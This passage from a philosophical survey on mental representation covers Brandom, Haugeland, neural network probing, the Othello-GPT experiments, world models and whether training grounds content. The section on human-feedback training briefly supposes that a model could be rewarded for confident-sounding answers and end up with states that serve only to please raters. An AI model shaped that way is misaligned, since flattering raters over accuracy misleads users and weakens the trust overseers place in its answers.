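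This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how the practices began. Suppose a group has a call for fruit, and one member makes the call at a stone. The others can glare at her without representing anything, and she may stop making the call there. But glaring only marks her call as unwelcome. If the whole group started making the call at stones, nobody would glare, but a claim that there was fruit would still be false. Hutto and Myin therefore have to explain how a habit of disapproval turns into a standard that the whole group could fail to meet. Thompson finds no such explanation in their book, and considers the book a proposal for an account rather than an account.

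Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, argues that Hutto and Myin apply a double standard. If they judged language as strictly as they judge basic minds, they would have to conclude that sentences have no content either, and if they judged basic minds as generously as they judge language, they would have to accept that basic minds represent. Hutto and Myin reply that the hard problem is impossible to solve only for people who limit themselves to covariation, structure and biological function. Their "relaxed" naturalism doesn't try to reduce everything to a few basic notions, so their account can also draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences.

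Relaxed naturalists need more than a longer list of sciences to answer Miłkowski. Developmental psychologists often describe children as learning what words mean and what other people believe, and these descriptions already refer to content. If a relaxed naturalist can take them at face value, Burge can also take vision scientists at face value when they call a perceptual state accurate.

Others question the division into two stages. Sterelny, in *Content, Control and Display*, suggests the opposite order, in which representations already guided behaviour and people's practices of interpreting one another grew out of that behaviour. Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word*, thinks the practices that involve content only extend earlier ways of acting, and so don't make minds different in kind. Carl Sachs, who defends a distinction much like Hutto and Myin's, worries that it separates the two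 kinds of cognition too sharply. He borrows Mark Lance's comparison to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between chess and boxing. When Anna sees a carton and judges that there is milk, she doesn't seem to be switching between two activities.

### The parrot that says "red"

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has a much more detailed account of what making a claim involves. He gives the example of a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it only has a capacity to respond differently to red things. A person who says that a wall is red also *commits* herself to its being coloured, and she can't consistently add that it is green all over. Others may ask what *entitles* her to the claim, and she can answer that she has just looked. Brandom (2018) holds that understanding an utterance means knowing what it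 commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

This gives Brandom an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose Anna and the parrot both say "red" in front of a white wall under a hidden red bulb. When someone tells Anna about the bulb, she loses her entitlement to the claim and should withdraw it. If "red" had meant "red, or white and lit by a red bulb", the news would have given her no reason to withdraw it. The parrot's response fits both meanings, but people's use of reasons to challenge and defend claims distinguishes them.

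On this view, infants and songbirds have only the sort of capacity the parrot has, at least until they can give reasons. Brandom can accept this because he is explaining conceptual thought. The view would be much less plausible as an account of all representation, given the evidence about ants.

It is harder to say whether commitments are non-representational. If undertaking a commitment means understanding that one has claimed the wall is red, Brandom has taken content for granted. His *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts with something like a game, in which each player keeps score of what everyone is committed and entitled to. A move can commit a player to some further moves and rule out others. An observer could describe which moves the players permit or punish without knowing what any move means. The game is connected to the world because some moves are responses to things people perceive,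 like the parrot's "red", and others lead to action.

But players can keep score incorrectly, and Brandom doesn't think the correct score is whatever the players accept. If it were, a whole community could never be mistaken. He therefore describes the game from the start in terms of what players *ought* to do. Brandom writes that applying a concept makes a person responsible and opens her to assessment by the rules she has made herself subject to. This doesn't obviously presuppose content, since a game can have rules without being about anything. But he doesn't derive these norms from the players' behaviour, so he leaves unexplained how these norms, and the standard of correctness they set, can exist in a world of physical causes.

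### Can an algorithm produce a speaker?

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asks whether an algorithm could combine simpler abilities into the abilities needed for language. Long division combines abilities in this way. To divide 84 by 7, a pupil notes that 7 goes into 8 once, subtracts 7 from 8 to get 1, brings down the 4 to make 14, notes that 7 goes into 14 twice, and writes 12. She only needs to be able to multiply, subtract, copy digits and follow the steps in order. Brandom takes the central claim of artificial intelligence to be that an algorithm could likewise combine some set of abilities, each of which a creature could have without language, into the ability to talk and think.

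If the claim is true, it would help anyone who wants to ground conceptual thought in non-representational capacities, because the algorithm would show what the thinking consists in. Brandom doubts the claim because of how people revise their beliefs. When Anna learns that the fridge was off all night, she should reconsider whether the milk is fresh, but not whether Paris is the capital of France. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any new fact could bear on almost any old one, so she has to ignore nearly all the possible connections. Many of these connections involve complicated properties that only a language user can pick out. A creature without language has no need to ignore them, so Brandom thinks its simpler abilities are unlikely to include the ability to do so.

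This is a reason for doubt rather than a proof. A system might consider only a few connections because it never searches for the others, and so ignore them without any special ability to do so. Whether it would usually consider the right ones is a separate question that has to be tested.

Brandom's alternative is training. A teacher shows, prompts and corrects, and relies on the learner to respond as learners of that kind usually do, much as Wittgenstein's teacher relies on a pupil to go on adding 2. No algorithm needs to specify how the learner gets from one stage to the next. But a history of training only explains how someone acquired an ability. Speaking isn't made up of the lessons that led to it in the way that long division is made up of multiplying and subtracting in a certain order. If Brandom is right, training supports the causal claim about capacities much better than it supports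 the constitution claim.

### Haugeland on getting things right

John Haugeland argues in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) that for thought to be answerable to the world, the thinker must insist on getting things right. He thought that neither biological functions nor social rules could make thought answerable in this way. He uses chess as a model. A bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour. If a player glances up and seems to see her opponent's bishop on a square of the wrong colour, she can't simply accept it. She looks again, or asks whether someone knocked the board. If such things kept happening and she could find no explanation, she would eventually have to admit that they weren't playing chess.

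For Haugeland, the player needs the skill to recognize pieces and moves, a grasp of what the game rules out, and a commitment to do something when what she sees conflicts with that grasp. A scientist is in the same position when an instrument gives a reading that her theory rules out. Both can learn from the object itself that they were wrong, even if everyone around them agreed with them. Haugeland thinks of this commitment as more like a resolve to stick to the game or the inquiry, and to give it up if it fails, than a promise to other people. He thought computers lacked any such commitment, and complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn".

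This explains better than glaring does how a whole group could be wrong. But Haugeland's commitment fails the test for a non-representational capacity more clearly than Brandom's does. The player has to take the bishop to be somewhere in order to notice that it can't be where it seems to be, and to exercise the commitment successfully is to get the facts right. Haugeland might accept this and say that commitment and content come together, with neither explaining the other. His requirement could then be a true condition on thought about objects, but not a ground of representation in the constitution claim's sense.

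One could weaken the requirement to detecting and correcting errors. A young songbird does this when it adjusts its song to match one it remembers, and one can describe the process without mentioning content. Haugeland would say that this leaves out what he cares about, since the bird never asks whether the song it remembers is the right one. But people don't question most of their standards either, and it isn't clear how often someone must do so before her thoughts count as being about the world.

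## What probing a neural network shows

Scientists inferred from the mistakes of ants on stilts that some state in an ant tracks its distance from the nest, and they didn't have to find the state to do so. Researchers can look for such states directly in artificial neural networks, because they can record every activation and change any of them while the network runs. They usually begin with a probe, which shows what information the activations carry. They need further experiments to find out whether the network uses that information, and the best-known ones concern a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

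### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish sentences about milk from other sentences.

1. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model and records the activations at one layer for each. Every sentence gives her a list of numbers, *h*.
2. She labels each sentence "milk" or "other".
3. She trains a classifier to predict the label from *h*, leaving the model itself unchanged.
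4. She scores the classifier on sentences that she kept out of its training.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). For each label, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights from *W*, and adds a constant from *b* to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, a layer with two units might have activations *h* = (2, 1). If the weights for "milk" are 1 and 0 and the constant is 1, the score for "milk" is 3. If the weights for "other" are 0 and 1 and the constant is 0, the score for "other" is 1. The softmax gives e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, for "milk" and 0.12 for "other". A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer of units between the activations and the scores.

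Training reduces the probe's *cross-entropy loss*, which is low when the probe gives high probabilities to the right labels. As Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, this loss also puts a lower limit on how much information the activations carry about the labels. If half the sentences are about milk, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each label without the activations. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.3 bits, the activations remove at least 0.7 bits of that uncertainty. A better probe might extract more, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

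Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to grammar in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. Language models learn to predict the next word, but a likely sentence need not be grammatical. People often produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and a grammatical sentence about something unusual can be very improbable. The researchers took 50,000 ordinary sentences and altered a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the altered copies, then tested the probes on sentences from standard tests of grammar. The probes separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' probabilities did.

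A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. With the model Gemma-2-9B, it scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence higher than a random unacceptable one about 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. The probes were worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as one would expect if the probes had detected something about grammar rather than meaning.

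### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe may score highly by computing a property that the network never computes. A network's activations usually preserve most of the input, so a probe with enough units of its own might compute the property from them. For example, if a network only stored the list of moves in a game, a powerful enough probe could compute the final position from that list.

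One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Another is the *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the researcher creates a control task by giving each word one of two labels at random and keeping that label in both the training and the test sentences. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can do well only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The following comparison of two probes uses invented numbers.

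| Probe | Nouns and verbs | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Large nonlinear | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved this by memorizing which words are nouns, so the linear probe's score is better evidence about the network.

Selectivity also has limits, because a probe too small to memorize thousands of random labels may still be able to compute something systematic itself. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can compute very little. Another is that a linear probe tests whether the information is in a form that later stages could easily use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but not in a form that a linear decoder could read. Still, no score on either task shows that the rest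 of the network uses the information.

### Erasing and editing

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations that carry it. Suppose a probe reads a noun's grammatical number from the first of two activations, with positive values for singular and negative values for plural. If the activations are (3, 4), she can erase the property by changing them to (0, 4), or edit it to plural by changing them to (−3, 4). She then runs the later layers on the altered activations and looks at what happens to the output.

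In a real network, the information is usually spread over hundreds of units, and several different linear probes may be able to read it. In *iterative null-space projection*, the researcher therefore trains a linear probe, removes the part of the activations it relies on, and repeats this with a new probe on what is left until linear probes no longer succeed. To edit activations with a nonlinear probe, she can calculate which small change would most increase the probability the probe assigns to the label she wants, make that change, and repeat.

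Such interventions can have side effects. Suppose another probe reads the tense of the verb from the sum of the two activations. Changing (3, 4) to (0, 4) lowers the sum from 7 to 4, so erasing the grammatical number also disturbs the tense. If the model then does worse, the disturbed tense could be the reason.

Harding therefore counts a change in the output as evidence only if it is what one would expect from losing the information. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the subject's number changes these to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its prediction may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular. Researchers can also compare the intervention with a random change of the same size.

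*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a large model writing two rhyming lines. Before the model began the second line, its activations carried information about the planned rhyme word. When researchers suppressed that word or put in a different one, the model wrote a different second line.

### A network that predicts Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of her opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another disc of her own. She then turns those discs over to her colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the board's state depends on the whole sequence of moves.

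In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next legal move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on a set of about 140,000 games between human players, minus some held back for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

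On new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on human games, and 0.01% after training on random games. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

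They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. An untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so the second comparison suggests that the nonlinear probes weren't working out the board from the moves.

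The opening of a game illustrates how they tested whether the network uses this information. If black starts with C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, and the centre of the board looks like this.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
| **F** | | | | |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white, C6 would be illegal because no black disc would lie between it and the white disc on E4, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. So if the network uses a state that corresponds to D5, editing that state should remove one move from its predictions and add three, even though the list of moves it received is unchanged.

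Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind, changing one square in each. They edited several layers in a row, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information and partly restored the original board. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. In 1,000 positions that could arise in a game, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they made no edit. In another 1,000 positions that could never arise, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

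The impossible positions provide the better evidence, because training could not have taught the network case by case which moves are legal in them. The board above with a white disc on D5 is one such position, since black could not have played C5 without turning that disc over.

### My discs and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white.

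| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If the activations encode "mine" and "yours", a linear probe for black would have to switch between detecting "mine" and detecting "yours" after every move, which a fixed set of weights cannot do. The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers probed for the wrong property, and the same could be true of any probe that fails. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a single-layer network, so a large part of the board must be fairly easy to work out.

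The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, and when they made an occupied square empty, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

But they also found that the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often arrived at the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read the whole board correctly. Most of the board is full by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might be able to predict legal moves without working out the whole board. Edits to the board state still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*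 (2025) summarizes the early research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This seems right for much of the game, but towards the end the network apparently does something else as well.

### Seven more models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how the information about different squares fits together. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven kinds of language model on the same two sets of games. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%. For human games, the error rates were 3.3% to 13.7% for one move and 21.9% to 37.2% for two.

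Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models with each other, instead of using probes, by looking for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. In one version of the test, the procedure had no information about which activations came from the same point in the same game. They report accuracies of up to 99% and very similar features across models, and they consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies.

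That claim seems too strong. Models trained on the same games could have similar activations because the same moves tend to follow one another, whether or not the activations encode a board. Even if they do encode one, the similarity doesn't show that any of the models uses it. The edits from 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of use, and recent authors still rely on them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the original study as striking evidence of an internal model of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels of evidence: the network predicts legal moves, a probe can read the board, and editing the encoded board changes the predictions.

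### Three criteria for representation

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a component of a network represents a property of its input:

- *Information*: its activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: its activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She takes these criteria from existing philosophical theories, including Shea's, and regards them as building blocks rather than a complete theory of representation. The criteria apply to parts of a system, not to the whole system.

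A successful probe establishes the first criterion. To test the second, a researcher erases the information, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. But nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, and they may not do it as her probe does. Harding therefore proposes that the erasure should stop every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers from recovering the information. In practice, a researcher can only train several such probes and test the erasure on each. She should also train probes for other properties, to check that the erasure has not affected those properties.

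To test the third criterion, a researcher examines a mistake the model has made. Suppose the model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and she suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. She edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, she has evidence that the original activations misrepresented the word. Finding no information about the word's type would not be evidence of misrepresentation, because activations that lack this information cannot get the type wrong.

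### One square of the board

The probes provide good evidence that Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the square D5. The published accuracies are averages over the whole board, so one would also want to check how accurate the probe for D5 is on its own.

The ideal test of use would make the state of D5 uncertain. In the position above, the network's predictions should then become less definite for B5, C6, D3 and F5, whose legality depends on D5, but not for C4 and E6, which are legal either way. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues instead replaced one definite state with another. When Nanda and colleagues "erased" a disc, they made the network treat the square as empty rather than removing the information about it. Still, the predictions changed in almost exactly the way the rules of Othello require, which is strong evidence that the network uses the information. For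 D5, one would also have to check that the edit didn't change the outputs of probes for the neighbouring squares, because it might have worked by changing the information about E5.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher could look for a game in which the network predicts an illegal move and the probe gives the wrong colour for D5. She could then correct the network's internal state for D5 and see whether the illegal move disappeared. The network trained on human games would be easier to study, because it makes about five mistakes in 100 predictions, while the one trained on random games makes only about one in 10,000. The published edits do the reverse of this test. They introduce a false state, and the network then predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. This makes it plausible that a false state could also arise without an edit and cause the same kind of error, and Harding's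 criterion requires only that this be possible.

So the activations for D5 probably meet all three criteria. But the task sets the standard for when they are wrong, and the researchers chose the task of predicting legal moves. Harding acknowledges that her notion of representation is relative to a chosen task. She leaves open whether a network's states would mean anything if nobody interpreted them.

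It is also unclear whether the activations are about a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that the link between each of the network's words and a square is a convention. Someone could use the same 60 words for lamps on a control panel that switch one another between two colours by the same rules. The network's training, its activations, and the results of every probe and edit would be the same. These experiments therefore support a claim about the structure of what the network tracks, but they give no reason to think it tracks discs rather than lamps.

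### Is it only a causal mediator?

John Krakauer and William Ramsey object to a similar way of testing for representations in brains. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that scientists would explain and predict just as much if they called a state that passes the test a *causal mediator*, meaning a step between a cause and its effect.

The objection also threatens Harding's criteria. The current in a doorbell's wire appears to meet all three, yet saying that it represents a visitor adds nothing to an explanation of how the bell works. The current carries information about whether someone is pressing the button. If an electrician cuts the wire, the bell no longer rings when it should, so the bell uses the current. If damp causes a short circuit, the bell rings although nobody is there, and it stops when the electrician corrects the current.

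Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend, for instance, on how higher-level computations use the state. The best reply is that Othello-GPT may well meet such a standard. The current in a doorbell always has the same effect, but the effect of D5's state depends on the states of the other squares. When D5 is white, for example, F5 is a legal move only because E5 is black. Someone who knows the rules of Othello and which activations correspond to which squares can predict the results of a huge number of edits, including ones that produce impossible boards. Someone who knows only that these activations lie between the input and the output would have to try each edit to learn its result.

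Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, provide a general framework for this reply. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher writes a simple algorithm, such as "work out the board, then find the legal moves", and pairs each of its variables with some of the network's activations. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to the activations produce matching outputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about representation are best explored alongside generalization and prediction. By that standard, the case for calling the doorbell's current a representation is weak, because the doorbell's algorithm is just "if someone presses the button, ring", and the label yields no further predictions.

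For Othello-GPT, this answers the objection that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation. It doesn't prove that the network's states have content, since a critic can reply that they are merely causal mediators arranged in the same pattern as the board. But the critic then needs to say what a state must do to have content, besides taking part in such a pattern and leading to errors when it is wrong, and "higher-level computation" is not yet a precise answer.

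Sprevak and Fallon also mention Kenneth Aizawa's response that evidence for representations need not come from correlations with the world. Scientists often posit states they haven't observed because those states would best explain what an animal does, as in the inference about the ants on stilts. With Othello-GPT, researchers can examine both its behaviour and its states.

### What counts as a world model

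Many researchers say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", but people use the term in very different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that experiments can test. It compares a direct description of the world with one obtained by feeding observations of the world into the network and applying a simple function, such as a linear probe, to the activations. The network contains a world model if the two descriptions approximately agree. For Othello, the direct description is the actual state of the board, the observations are the list of moves, and the second description is the board state the probe reads from the activations.

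They add further conditions, because this definition alone is too easy to satisfy:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could produce the description straight from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no such function could produce it from the network's output.
- It is *causal* if the description predicts how some aspect of the output varies, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output.
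- It is *local* if all this holds only for some of the situations the network deals with.

Statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography. So when a probe in 2023 recovered the locations of cities from a language model's activations, the model may not have had to learn them in the sense the first condition requires. In Othello, a linear function of the moves can determine which squares are occupied but generally not the colour of the discs, so the information about colour seems to count as learned. It also seems to be emergent, since many different boards allow the same legal moves. The edits show that the network's model of the board is causal, but the shortcuts late in the game suggest that it isn't complete.

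The definition does not require the network to be able to simulate the effects of actions, or its states to be capable of misrepresenting anything. Krakauer and Ramsey could therefore accept that Othello-GPT has a world model and still deny that it represents a board.

A system can perform well without having a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses without error from a table of all possible sequences of moves, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would be unhelpful to say that the program had a model of the game.

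### From the parts to the whole

The program with the table also shows why probes cannot determine what a whole system can do. It has the capacity to predict positions, although it contains no state that tracks the board from move to move. A network can also contain such a state without having the capacity. If an engineer copied Othello-GPT and scrambled the last two layers of the copy, probes on the sixth layer would give the same results for both networks, but only the original could predict legal moves.

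Edits would reveal that difference, because they depend on the later layers. But they test the network on one task, in conditions the researchers chose, so a successful edit can make a capacity seem much broader than it is. Some of Yuan and Søgaard's models were right about the next move in more than 90% of human games but failed about a third of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row. Checking that a probe reads the current board correctly would not reveal this weakness.

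The accounts that explain representation in terms of discrimination, skill or the Background are mostly about capacities of a whole person or animal. Othello-GPT's activations may track whether the disc on D5 is black, but the network has never received any input from a disc, and the version trained on random games never learned to try to win. To find out whether the network can discriminate anything or has a skill, researchers would have to vary its inputs and its task, and observe how the whole network behaves.

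## Whether training gives networks functions that fix content

When researchers call one of Othello-GPT's internal states wrong, they judge it by a task they chose. Teleosemantic theories base the standard of correctness on a state's history instead, and a trained network has a history of small corrections to its weights. If training gives a network's states functions, as learning and natural selection do in animals, those states could be right or wrong regardless of what anyone later says about them. But many language models learn only from text, so any functions their states acquire might concern words rather than the things words describe.

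### One step of training

Engineers adjust weights by *gradient descent*. Imagine a tiny language model that chooses between only two next words, "fridge" and "car". One of its units has an activation of 1 when the text mentions milk and 0 when it doesn't. The weight from this unit to "fridge" is 0 and the weight to "car" is 1.

1. The model reads "There is milk in the". The unit's activation is 1, so "fridge" scores 0 and "car" scores 1. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 27% and 73%.
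2. The next word in the text is "fridge". The loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3.
3. For each weight, the program calculates how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose. In this model, that is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct word, multiplied by the unit's activation. The results are −0.73 for "fridge" and 0.73 for "car".
4. The program subtracts half of each result from the corresponding weight. The weights are now 0.37 and 0.63.
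5. If the model reads the same words again, it gives "fridge" a probability of 43%.

If the text had not mentioned milk, the activation would have been 0 and neither weight would have changed. So the unit gains influence over the prediction of "fridge" because it was active when "fridge" came next. Similarly, the brain state in Dretske's example comes to control the animal's arm because it occurred when there was a peanut on the left. In a larger network, the program also adjusts the earlier weights that determine when the unit is active. Training on a later sentence may reverse a change, so the connections that last are mostly those that keep reducing the loss.

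Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training by gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for the purposes of teleosemantics. On their view, the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

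Another difference is that frogs had to catch some flies before natural selection could favour the reflex, whereas the tiny model got the word wrong and the program calculated what would have helped. A theory that derives functions from past successes therefore doesn't apply to the first step, but it does apply later in training, when the program preserves connections that have already improved many predictions. This makes training more like learning from feedback, which Shea's task functions already cover, than like evolution. But not everything in a trained network has a function, and some activations may be by-products, like the thump of a heart.

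### Words or the world

The obvious function for a language model is to predict the next word, but some of its internal states could concern something other than words. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps frogs reproduce, but that doesn't mean every state in a frog represents offspring. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, concluding that predicting words is all a model does because its first stage of training rewarded nothing else.

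Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could predict a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks to predict sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. This is good evidence that training networks to predict can favour internal states that track the source of a sequence. But the hidden state in that experiment determined the odds of the next symbol, whereas in ordinary text, what people tend to write can predict the next word better than the facts do.

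Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example in which whether a language model's answer is correct depends on its task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. The model still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

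Williams thinks a model's training determines its task. The first stage, pre-training, rewards only the prediction of the next word, so it reinforces a common falsehood as readily as a common truth. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

### From a dictionary to vectors

The worry that a machine might have only words is older than language models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters would only lead to more strings.

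*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models, which turn each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers. Unlike symbols, which programmers can choose arbitrarily, a model's vectors depend on how people use words. "Milk" and "cream" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together. But this similarity doesn't connect either word to actual milk or cream.

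Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it represents, such as milk.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as those involved in tasting or pouring milk.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other linguistic representations, such as that of the word "cow".
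- *Communicative grounding* consists in speakers adjusting their representations to each other, for instance to agree on which carton they mean.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a body of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) explains that, in their view, the other kinds connect representations only to one another, presuppose the content they are meant to establish, or rely on something else that needs grounding. For example, connecting the word "milk" to a camera image helps only if something makes the image represent milk.

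In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. First, a state of the system must carry information about something in the world. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce. They do not claim that a system meeting these conditions understands language or has a mind.

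They think text can satisfy the first condition, because people who have dealt with milk write about it, and what they write affects the model's weights. The connection is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. Williams is more doubtful, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false. This is a bigger problem for information about particular situations than for general facts. A model could learn from many texts that milk is white, but the word "milk" is poor evidence that there is any in Anna's fridge.

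### Answers that people prefer

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the language model's weights.

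Suppose a model gives two answers when asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney". The raters prefer the first, so training strengthens the states that led to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because their success depended on what the world is like. Williams agrees that this training differs from pre-training, since a false answer can now be eliminated partly because it is false.

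The argument works best when raters know the answer or can check it. If raters approve of an answer because it is true, its truth helps to explain why training preserved the states that produced it, much as the nourishment in flies helps to explain why frogs snap at them. This is a reason to doubt that the model's function is just to win approval. The reason doesn't apply when raters are mistaken or can't check the answer. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney", and they might reward an answer they couldn't check because it sounded confident. So the same model could have states whose functions concern the world on subjects the raters knew about, and states that function only to please raters on other subjects.

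Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may be enough to give a model functions that fix content in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps it predict the next move. Even there, the function might concern only the structure of the game, since Othello-GPT could have received the same training from records of lamps switching colour.

### Cameras and robot arms

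Coelho Mollo and Millière think cameras and robot arms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things in the world. A model that receives images may learn only patterns in the pixels. A language model that sends commands to a robot doesn't become able to refer to cartons just because another part of the robot moves a carton.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière find a more promising case in *vision-language-action models*, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Engineers train these models on combinations of images, language, information about the robot's own body, and records of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about certain outcomes in the world.

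Suppose a state in a robot's network tracks the position of a milk carton, and training strengthens it because the robot's gripper closes on the carton. This gives a clearer standard than a conversation does, since nobody has to understand a sentence for the gripper to succeed. But if training only compares the robot's movements with recorded ones, the immediate standard is to match the recording, just as the standard in pre-training is to match the text. The recorded movements may have succeeded because they reached a carton, but it is still unclear whether the state's function concerns cartons or recordings.

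### Borrowed functions

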